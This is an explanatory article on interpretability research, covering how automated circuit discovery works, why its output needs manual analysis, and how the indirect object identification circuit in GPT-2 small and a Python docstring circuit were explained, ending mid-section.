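# Explaining a discovered circuit: the manual analysis that follows automated circuit discovery in language models

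## What automated circuit discovery returns and what it leaves unexplained

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. The network learns its procedures during training, as millions or billions of numerical weights, and researchers try to work back from those weights to a description a person can follow. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

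Most of this work studies one behaviour at a time, such as completing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that matters for that behaviour. Finding this subset is called localization, and algorithms have been able to do it automatically since 2023. The explanation step is separate and involves working out what each component computes and how the components together produce the behaviour. People have mostly done this by hand, and according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), it has typically taken several researchers and a lot of time.

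### The parts of a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers, which receive text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to this vector, and the running sum at each token's position is called the residual stream. A component can affect components in later layers only by adding to this sum, which they take as input.

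Attention heads move information from one place in the text to another. A head performs two computations that an analyst can study separately. The first decides where the head looks. The head derives a "query" from the current token and a "key" from that token and each earlier one, and the better a key matches the query, the more weight that place gets. These weights are the attention pattern. The second computation decides what the head copies from the places it looks at. In symbols, the head's output at position $i$ is

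$$h_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ select and rewrite what gets copied. An analyst can therefore know exactly where a head looks and still not know what it takes from there.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time and transform the information already there. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis and had much less success understanding them.

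At the end, the model converts the last residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them out with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token. It therefore makes sense to credit a single head with a share of the answer.

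### Measuring what a component contributes

Analysts usually measure how well the model performs the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit (score) of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", it could be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". A component that raises the logits of all city names equally doesn't change this difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this metric more than the alternatives, but they point out that it also rises when an intervention only lowers the wrong answer's logit.

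The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. This is crude because the model's activations on the Colosseum prompt also encode that the text is English and concerns a location, and ablation can remove all of this at once. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces the component's output with the same component's output on another prompt, so only the information that differs between the two prompts changes.

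In an example with invented numbers, a model completing "The Colosseum is in" gives "Rome" a logit of 15 and "Paris" 11, so the logit difference ("Rome" minus "Paris") is +4. On "The Eiffel Tower is in", the logits are 11 and 13, a difference of −2. The analyst reruns the Colosseum prompt, replaces one attention head's output with its output from the Eiffel Tower run, and lets all later components recompute. "Rome" now gets 13.5 and "Paris" 12.5. The difference has fallen from +4 to +1, three of the six points separating the prompts, so this head accounts for about half the gap. Patching a second head the same way leaves the difference at +3.9, so that head hardly matters for this contrast, though it may matter on other prompts.

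Patching an activation from the altered prompt into the original one tests whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour. Patching in the reverse direction tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results, as they do whenever a model has a backup for a component. Path patching is a narrower version that limits the change to chosen routes between components.

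A candidate circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. If the circuit alone gave a logit difference of +3.6 in the example, it would retain 90% of the model's +4. This figure depends heavily on which connections are ablated. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared a strict test, which keeps only the connections that the algorithm selected, with a common looser one, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component that sends at least one selected connection. The looser test raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

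### How ACDC finds a circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that earlier researchers had all followed the same workflow to find circuits by hand. They chose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, and decided how finely to divide the model. Then they patched repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour did not need. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the patching.

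1. The researcher represents the model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, together with the input and the output. An edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output from the residual stream, including components many layers further on.
2. The researcher supplies prompts that show the behaviour, a matching set of corrupted prompts that do not, and a threshold $\tau$.
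3. ACDC starts from the complete graph and goes through the nodes backwards, from the output towards the input. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time and cuts each provisionally. To cut an edge means to patch it: the receiving component gets the sender's output from the corrupted prompt.
4. After each cut, ACDC runs the model and compares its predictions with those of the intact model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the graph so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ the graph without the edge, the cut becomes permanent when
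$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau.$$
5. When no nodes remain, ACDC returns the edges that survived.

Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the graph so far has a divergence of 0.20. Cutting one edge raises the divergence to 0.22, an increase of 0.02, so ACDC removes that edge. Cutting the next would raise it from 0.22 to 0.33, which exceeds the threshold, so ACDC keeps it. Each test runs on the graph left by earlier cuts, so small losses can accumulate, and the order of the tests can change the result. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output. ACDC removed the first head, because the second could still produce the output, and then kept the second. The resulting subgraph doesn't show that the first head could also produce the output.

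ACDC runs the model separately for every edge, and even a small language model has tens of thousands of edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced edge attribution patching in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. This method uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass, and keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects.

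### What is in the output

An automated circuit discovery method returns a list of components, a list of the edges between them and, depending on the method, a score for each edge that measures how much the metric changes without it. GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 attention heads, so knowing which ten or twenty to examine helps a great deal.

Automated circuit discovery returns a list of edges but does not identify what information each edge carries. Conmy and colleagues state that ACDC is limited to hypotheses in which a path either matters or does not. An edge between two heads may carry a word's identity, its position, or the fact that the word has occurred before, and the edge's score is compatible with all three.

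The list also does not give the role of a component. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, earlier analysts had found that one head did different jobs at two places in the text. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the same model and concluded that nobody could infer this from ACDC's output at any level of detail they tried. Their graph split each head into its query, key and value computations but did not separate places in the text, so the same nodes represented both jobs. A graph with a node for each position would have separated the two places, but it would have required much more computation, and the analyst would still have had to work out what the head did at each.

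Without knowing the contents and roles, an analyst cannot write the algorithm down as a procedure that someone could run. The list also doesn't show how the model handles other inputs. Conmy and colleagues' main example came from 50 prompts that all followed one sentence template, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results are evidence only about the prompts used. The choice of corrupted prompts limits the results further. If an analyst contrasts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching finds the components that treat the two people differently. It misses any component that determines that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts.

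Discovery methods usually average each edge's score over all the prompts and return one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumes the model handles every prompt with the same mechanism. If the model used one mechanism for half the prompts and another for the rest, the output would be a single subgraph that blends the two.

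More recent search methods have mostly kept this division of labour. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent by reinforcement learning to prune, and states in its background section that it automates only the search, not the interpretation of components. *S^3martCirc* (2026) is a partial exception because it builds an abstract, quantitative notion of a component's role into the search.

### Two algorithms with the same subgraph

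A toy example shows how much room this leaves. Take a model with two attention heads, A in the first layer and B in the second, and prompts in which the last word has occurred once before, always six places earlier. The model should give the word that followed the first occurrence:

*red cup mill oak salt pine red* → *cup*

At every position, head A records the previous word in the residual stream. Head B could use these records in two ways. It could match, by finding the second position, where "red" is recorded as the previous word, and copying the word that stands there. This algorithm is "find the earlier copy and take the next token". Or it could count, by going four places back to "mill" and copying the word recorded there, "cup". This amounts to "take the token five places back".

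ACDC can be run on both versions with corrupted prompts that change the words and scramble the position signals (Conmy and colleagues scrambled these signals for two of their test models). Both versions need the edges from the input to A and to B, from A to B, and from B to the output. If both give "cup" the same logit, their faithfulness is also identical.

| | Matching | Counting |
|---|---|---|
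| Head A | notes the previous word | notes the previous word |
| Head B | finds the note "red", copies the word there | goes four places back, copies the note there |
| Edges in the circuit | input→A, input→B, A→B, B→output | input→A, input→B, A→B, B→output |
| Answer when the copies are six places apart | cup | cup |
| Answer when the copies are eight places apart | cup | oak |

The two models differ only in the last row, where the gap is two words longer. Given *red cup mill oak salt pine lake fog red*, the matching model still outputs "cup", while the counting model outputs "oak". No search over the original prompts could have shown this difference, because both algorithms give the same answers on those prompts.

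A finer graph, with separate nodes for B's query, key and value, would distinguish these two models, because the edge from A would lead to the key in the matching model and to the value in the counting model. In other cases, even the finer graph looks the same. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies one in a one-layer transformer. The training sequences contain a trigger token, an answer, some filler and the trigger again, with the same amount of filler before each trigger. The model can match tokens, or it can compute the answer's position from the length of the text, since the answer is at $(T+1)/2$ when the second trigger is at position $T$. Both solutions reach 100% accuracy on the training data. Both also use the query and key of the same attention layer, and in a simplified form of the mathematics the learned weights are a sum of a positional term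 and a matching term. Only test sequences with unequal amounts of filler distinguish the two solutions.

Kawata and colleagues also proved what tips the balance. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with filler length $\ell$, the deciding quantity is

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

$R$ equals 1 when there is a single filler length, and it falls as the lengths become more varied. The model learns to match when $R$ is below a threshold that shrinks in proportion to the number of different trigger tokens. It learns a shortcut that fails on some new sequences when $R$ is above a slightly different threshold of the same order. The counting model is therefore a realistic concern whenever the training text is regular enough.

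Matching does occur in trained language models. Elhage and colleagues found it in a two-layer model by studying attention patterns and weights. The model had a previous-token head in the first layer and what they named "induction heads" in the second. When they tested the model on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, the heads still found the earlier copies.

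A single circuit can have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons, which computes the logical function XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, there were 535.8 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistently with the activations. A network this small, trained on a single function, may be an unusually bad case, because the count dropped when they trained networks on several functions at once. But the count rose with network size, and none of the networks in their size comparison had exactly one interpretation.

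Circuits with different structures may also implement the same algorithm. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure, but edges specific to one set of words also worked for the others, and the team found no reliable evidence of different computations. Comparing the structure of two circuits therefore gives only weak evidence about whether they implement the same algorithm.

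Analysts instead work in a loop, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes as decomposition, description and validation, with a return to one of the first two whenever validation fails. In the toy example, the analyst would start by observing head B's attention pattern. From the last word, a matching head would attend to "cup" and a counting head to "mill", so the pattern may suggest a functional hypothesis, a testable claim about what the head reads, computes and passes on. The analyst then tests it with an intervention for which the rival hypotheses predict different results, here a change of distance. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow variations between prompts while exploring, and a wide range that varies everything the hypothesis mentions for confirmation. If the model answers "cup" at every distance, the result rules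 out counting, and matching survives. If it answers "cup" only up to a distance of ten, neither hypothesis is right as it stands, and the analyst has to revise the account of head B or check whether the search dropped a component.

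## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small: how heads were given roles

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applied this loop to a complete behaviour of GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The paper calls this task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause and John is its subject. Its explanation covers 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and assigns each one of seven roles. The IOI circuit is now among the most studied in the field, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* shows that GPT-5 can name heads and their roles from memory.

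Wang and colleagues had no discovery algorithm available, so they localized the circuit by hand as well. Each time they found a group of heads, they worked out what it did and used the answer to decide where to search next.

### The task and the comparison prompts

The prompts came from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of them, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A three-step algorithm is enough to solve the task:

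1. Find all the names in the text (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Correct answers alone don't show that GPT-2 Small works this way. To study the model's internals, Wang and colleagues needed comparison prompts that kept the grammar but removed the repeated name, which identifies the answer. They filled the same templates with three different names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to".

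### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find which heads act directly on a given component, leaving out effects that pass through other heads. The analyst picks one attention head as the sender and one or more receivers, which may be the final logits or the query, key or value input of later heads. The procedure then has five steps.

1. Run the model on the original prompt (Mary and John) and on the comparison prompt (Alice, Bob and Carol), and store all activations.
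2. Start a new run on the original prompt. Give the sender its output from the comparison prompt, and freeze every other attention head at its output from the original prompt.
3. Let the MLP layers and the normalization steps recompute, and record what each receiver would now get. Because the other heads are frozen, the change can't have travelled through any of them.
4. Run the original prompt once more with only the receivers set to their recorded values. Everything after the receivers recomputes as usual.
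5. Compare the logit difference in this last run with that of the untouched model, and average over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

A large drop means that the route from sender to receiver carries information the model needs for the task, though not which information.

### Name movers: the heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. When they patched the paths from each head to the logits at the final word, "to", only a few late heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference (head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero). Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

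The first clue to what the three helpful heads do was that, from "to", they placed an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary". Wang and colleagues hypothesized that these heads attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to, and labelled them name mover heads.

Attention patterns alone could not show that a head copied the names it attended to, so *Interpretability in the Wild* used two tests. The first measured, over 500 prompts, the correlation between how much a head attended to a name and how far its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit. The correlation was above 0.81. The second test did not use the head's attention pattern. It took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices to simulate the head attending only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The copy score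 is the share of 1,000 such samples in which the original name was among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

The two harmful heads also attended to names, but they lowered the logits of those names. Their copy score was 98% when computed with the negative of the matrices. Wang and colleagues named them negative name mover heads and speculated that they help the model hedge, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training.

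### S-inhibition heads: how the name movers avoid "John"

Name movers copy any name they attend to, so the choice between Mary and John must depend on what determines where they attend. Of the three inputs that could matter, the copy test had already accounted for the values. The key at "Mary" is unlikely to contain much information about the task, because that word comes before John's name is repeated. This left the query, which each name mover computes at the final "to".

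Wang and colleagues ran path patching with the name movers' queries as receivers and found four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads therefore reduce the name movers' attention to the subject (S), and the researchers named them S-inhibition heads. From "to", these heads placed an average of 51% of their attention on the second "John".

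A head that attends to the second "John" could pass on two kinds of signal. A token signal would carry the name itself and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" wherever it appears. A position signal would carry the location of the first "John" and reduce their attention to that position, whatever word is there. In normal prompts, the two signals always point to the same word. Wang and colleagues separated them by building prompts in which they point to different words, and inserting the four heads' outputs from those prompts into the original run.

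- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave" keeps the name signal and reverses the position signal, because the first "John" now stands where "Mary" was.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave" reverses both.
- New random names in the old places keep the position signal and make the name signal irrelevant.

Combining these changes gave six conditions, with the following logit differences ("Mary" minus "John").

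| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two signals roughly add up. If $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal, the logit difference is approximately

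$$2.31\,s_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,s_{\text{tok}},$$

with an average error of 7% of the original value. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name. When the two conflict, the model follows position and prefers "John", as the −0.99 in the top right cell shows.

This is the most informative experiment in the study because it identifies what information an edge carries, which cannot be learned from a discovery algorithm's score. It does not establish how the signal represents position. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to encode mostly the distance between the two "John"s. To test this, they replaced the heads' outputs with those from prompts that had longer openings but the same distance. The logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before, 3.57 after), which supports their hypothesis.

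### The heads that detect the repetition

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but pass on the position of the first, so some earlier head must have moved that position information to the second "John". Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four heads with a clear effect, all acting at the second "John". The four heads formed two pairs with different attention patterns, and path patching into the keys of one pair identified two more heads in earlier layers.

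| Role label | Heads | Attention in the example | Test on random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0 | from the second "John" to the first | both among the three heads that attend most to an earlier copy of the current token |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9 | from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first | both among the five heads that attend most to the token after an earlier copy |
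| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | from "went" to the first "John" | the two heads that attend most to the preceding token |

The test in the last column used 100 random tokens followed by the same 100. These sequences have no grammar or names, so the heads' behaviour on them can't depend on the IOI templates.

To check that the two pairs supply the position signal, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from sentences in which that signal was altered. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with a different repeated name in the same places, it fell by less than 8% as much.

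The explanation can now run forwards through the example:

1. At "went", the previous-token heads record that the word before was "John".
2. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads find the first "John" directly, and the induction heads find "went" through that record. Both write down where the first "John" stands.
3. At "to", the S-inhibition heads pick this up from the second "John" and add it to the name movers' queries.
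4. The name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

The evidence is weaker for the early part of this chain than for the end. Induction heads normally copy the token they attend to, so here they would predict "went". In this circuit their output instead serves as a pointer to a location, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how. They also lacked the time to check whether the duplicate-token heads' weights match identical tokens and copy position information. They labeled three more heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9), which act through the S-inhibition heads' keys, as "fuzzy" duplicate-token and induction heads because their attention was less clear-cut.

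The explanation gives roles only to attention heads, although the model also needs its MLP layers for this task. The model still performed well when any single MLP layer after the first was removed, but removing all of those layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

### What ACDC reproduced

Conmy and colleagues later tested ACDC on this circuit. With a threshold of 0.0575, the algorithm finished in eight minutes on one GPU. It returned nine heads, including name movers and S-inhibition heads. All nine were among the 26, and together they were sufficient to do the task. The paper's appendix lists previous-token heads both among the classes recovered and among those missed.

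The negative name movers were harder to find. ACDC did not recover them at any threshold when it optimized the logit difference. These heads lower the logit difference, so ACDC could remove them without reducing it. With KL divergence and a much lower threshold of 0.00398, ACDC did include them, but the resulting graph of 443 edges also contained several heads absent from the manual circuit.

ACDC thus reproduced part of the backward search. It did not reproduce the copy scores, the separation of name and position, or the tests on random tokens, which turned the list of heads into an explanation of how the model does the task. The manual search also used intermediate findings to decide where to look next, which ACDC doesn't do. Wang and colleagues searched for heads that affect the name movers' queries because they had already established what the values did.

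### Backup heads and the three criteria

Several heads appeared to do each job, so Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average over comparison prompts from the same template. Under their explanation, the model should then have failed, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had done little before, now wrote "Mary" to the output.

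They called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers", using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John", while head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it. The eight share a label because they all contribute after the knockout, which is a weaker basis for a role than the evidence for the name movers.

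The discovery also showed that faithfulness is not enough, because a circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave out a duplicate head, as in the toy model where either of two heads sufficed. Wang and colleagues therefore used three criteria. Below, $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $K$ a set of heads to remove.

**Faithfulness** compares $F(C)$ with $F(M)$. The circuit came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, retaining 87% of its performance. A smaller circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and some of the others came within 0.1, so an analyst using only this measure would have preferred the less complete explanation.

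**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads, so that

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small for every $K$ within the circuit. With 26 heads there are too many sets to try. Random sets gave small gaps, and so did whole classes, such as all the name movers. The smaller circuit did visibly worse on these. But when Wang and colleagues built up $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, and the full circuit then did no better than the smaller one. The sets responsible mixed several classes. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and nobody could say what was missing from the circuit to cause the gap.

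**Minimality** means that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the team looked for a set $K$ of other heads such that removing the head changed the result once $K$ was also removed. With the other three S-inhibition heads removed, removing head 7.9 reduced the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. For the backup head 9.0, the drop was only from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the model's score and the smallest effect in the circuit. All 26 heads passed, though some did so by a small margin.

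The circuit therefore passes faithfulness and minimality but fails the hardest version of completeness. That failure concerns localization, and it doesn't undermine what the tests showed about individual name movers or S-inhibition heads. But it does mean the model can do the task in ways that the forward account above leaves out.

### Negative name movers as copy suppression

The label "negative name mover" described what heads 10.7 and 11.10 did on IOI prompts. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general function. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". On an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", the correct answer, so the head attends to "Mary" and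 lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the model's top choice.

Two of the tests used the weights. For every token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues computed what the head would write if it attended only to that token. In 84.70% of cases, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. They then computed which token the head would attend to most when the model was predicting a given token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself.

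A third test measured how much of the head's behaviour this accounts for. They stripped the head down to copy suppression by ablating its output from all but the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from those kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. If $D_{\text{strip}}$ is the average KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and those with the stripped head, and $D_{\text{abl}}$ the same with the head's direct effect ablated, the share explained is

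$$1-\frac{D_{\text{strip}}}{D_{\text{abl}}}=76.9\%.$$

This is stronger evidence than the IOI study had for any head, because it covers general text and quantifies what is left unexplained. The share depends on the measure, however, and was 45% when McDougall and colleagues used the absolute change in the model's loss. The account of attention is also incomplete. Computing the head's attention from the predicted tokens alone recovered 25% of its effect, and adding related words and fitted corrections for each token raised this to 61%. Something else in the residual stream, which the researchers could not identify, helps determine where the head attends.

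Such heads may still form to hedge, as Wang and colleagues had suggested. Head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. McDougall and colleagues caution that this reduction may be a side effect, and that such heads may instead form to correct naive copying by earlier layers.

### Why other heads compensate

Copy suppression also explains part of the backup effect. When an analyst removes the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so heads 10.7 and 11.10 have less to suppress and the logit of "Mary" recovers. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation on IOI prompts to these two heads.

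The backup heads contribute differently, by copying names. They attend less to a name when the name movers are already writing it, so when the name movers are removed, they attend to "Mary" more and copy it. Wang and colleagues had guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, in a weaker form, in models trained without dropout, so this part of the compensation doesn't require dropout.

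Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked whether compensating components switch on after damage or respond all the time. A knockout can't settle this, because it compares only two states. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of a component's signal, with 1 for its normal value, 0 for a neutral midpoint and −1 for the value on a prompt with the opposite answer. A later component's contribution to the answer then followed a straight line,

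$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

If, for illustration, the constant is 0.3 and the slope $\gamma$ is −0.3, a head contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.3 when the signal is neutral and 0.6 when it is reversed. The constant contribution of 0.3 is present in all three states, but in the intact model an opposing term cancels it, and that term shrinks as the signal does. An analyst who saw only the intact and neutral states would wrongly conclude that the head had been inactive and then switched on. On the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the line, all with negative slopes. The name "backup" is misleading for those seven, since they respond to the name movers in the intact model too. The other three heads remain unexplained, and most of the paper's evidence comes from a true-or-false task in other models.

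### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

Wang and colleagues tested a prediction of the three-step algorithm. If the model finds the answer by removing repeated names, a second mention of Mary should make errors more likely. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day," the average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time. An extra mention of John instead left the logit difference at 3.64, so the added length did not cause the drop.

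Repetition clearly matters, but the algorithm would remove both names here and have nothing left to output, whereas the model still ranked "Mary" above the other name in about three quarters of cases. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied this discrepancy by running both the full model and the original 26-head circuit on prompts that mention Mary one or two extra times.

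| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| One extra "Mary" | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Two extra "Mary"s | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit outperformed the full model because of how it was evaluated. Wang and colleagues had defined the circuit by position as well as by head, and in it only the second "John" has a route into the duplicate-token heads. The evaluation replaces everything outside the circuit with average values, including the routes from the extra "Mary". The circuit therefore cannot detect that Mary's name repeats, and it suppresses John every time. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the repeated "John" and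 the repeated "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new prompts and found that only the same 26 heads mattered. With one extra "Mary", adding 10 edges from it lowered the circuit's logit difference to 1.621, but only narrowed the gap between circuit and model from 0.60 to 0.50. With two, adding 20 edges lowered the logit difference to 0.974 and narrowed the gap from 1.95 to 0.25. Both values were slightly below the model's. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 favour the repeated "John" even in the full model, which helps to explain why the model still tends to answer "Mary". How the model chooses between two repeated names is less clear. The order of the names affects performance, and previous-token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever came first, so they proposed that the choice happens there, but left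 the details to future work.

They describe these results as the circuit generalizing well. That is fair for the heads, whose roles carried over to sentences that weren't used to find them, but not for the algorithm, because "remove every repeated name" describes the model's behaviour only when one name repeats. A better description is that the heads weaken attention to repeated names by different amounts, and the name movers copy whichever name keeps the most attention.

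### A simpler circuit for the same task

A transformer can solve the task without GPT-2 Small's four stages of heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models without MLP layers only on a symbolic version of the task. Each input has a start marker, two different names from a set of six, a repeat of one of them, and a marker at which the model must give the other name.

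A model with one layer and one head failed. It gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads in the same layer, and no more parameters than before, accuracy was 100%. The first head attends to both opening names and writes roughly their sum. The second attends to the repeated mention and to the name that occurs once, and writes roughly the difference between the right name and the wrong one. In the example, the final residual stream is then approximately

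$$(\text{Mary}+\text{John})+(\text{Mary}-\text{John})=2\,\text{Mary}.$$

The division is imperfect because the second head's output also points partly towards the sum. Another model, with two layers of one head each, solved the task by a third method. Its second head used the first head's output to determine where to attend, and removing that input from the second head's queries eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy.

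An analyst therefore can't infer a model's algorithm from the task, even when the task is this small and the model always answers correctly. The comparison can't establish Adhikari's argument that GPT-2 Small's circuit may be more complex than necessary because the model learned many tasks at once. The six names allow only 60 different inputs, and every training batch contained all 60, so the two-head model never had to handle a new sentence, a different length or a third mention of a name. GPT-2 Small handles all of these with the same heads it uses for other text.

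## The docstring circuit: following information through a four-layer model

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, removed one piece of information from the prompt at a time and traced which layers and token positions depended on it. Wang and colleagues had instead followed the IOI circuit backwards from the output, one group of heads at a time. The docstring model had four attention layers and no MLP layers, and was trained on a mix of natural language and Python code. Heimersheim and Janiak chose a task that this model could do and a similar three-layer model could not.

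### The task and three ways to solve it

A docstring is the description at the start of a Python function. One common style lists the function's arguments in the order of the definition, each after the marker `:param`:

```
def f(self, load, size, files, last):
    """river table morning
    :param load: green summer
    :param size: paper village
    :param
```

The right continuation is `files`, and the model predicted the right name about 75% of the time. All the names and descriptions were random words, so the model had to get the answer from the definition. Heimersheim and Janiak listed three algorithms that would produce it:

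- **Docstring induction:** take the argument documented last (`size`), find it in the definition, and output the argument that follows it there.
- **Line counting:** on the third `:param` line, output the third argument.
- **Inhibition:** start from all the arguments in the definition, suppress those that have already occurred twice, and prefer the earliest of the rest. This resembles the account of the IOI circuit.

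They were fairly certain that the model used at least the first two to some degree. To study docstring induction alone, they added arguments to the definition so that the other two algorithms would give wrong answers. Here is an example with `mode` and `path` in front:

| Algorithm | `load, size, files, last` | `mode, path, load, size, files, last` |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring induction | `files` | `files` |
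| Line counting | `files` | `load` |
| Inhibition | `files` | `mode` |

On the altered prompts, the model chose the right argument 56% of the time, down from 75% before the change. A random pick among six would be right 17% of the time. Accuracy may have dropped because line counting no longer helped. Heimersheim and Janiak instead attributed the drop to the next word being less predictable when a docstring skips the first two arguments. Either way, their circuit explains the model's behavior on the altered prompts. They did not investigate why the model has more than one algorithm, or how the algorithms combine on ordinary docstrings.

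The study measured the logit of the correct argument name minus the highest logit among all the wrong argument names, with that highest logit found again in each run. This difference averaged only 0.5. Because the metric compares only argument names, the study doesn't cover how the model knows that an argument name should come next.

### Removing one piece of information at a time

Each experiment used 50 prompts and corrupted versions of them, in which random words replaced some of the argument names. Heimersheim and Janiak patched activations from the corrupted prompts into runs on the original prompts and checked whether performance fell.

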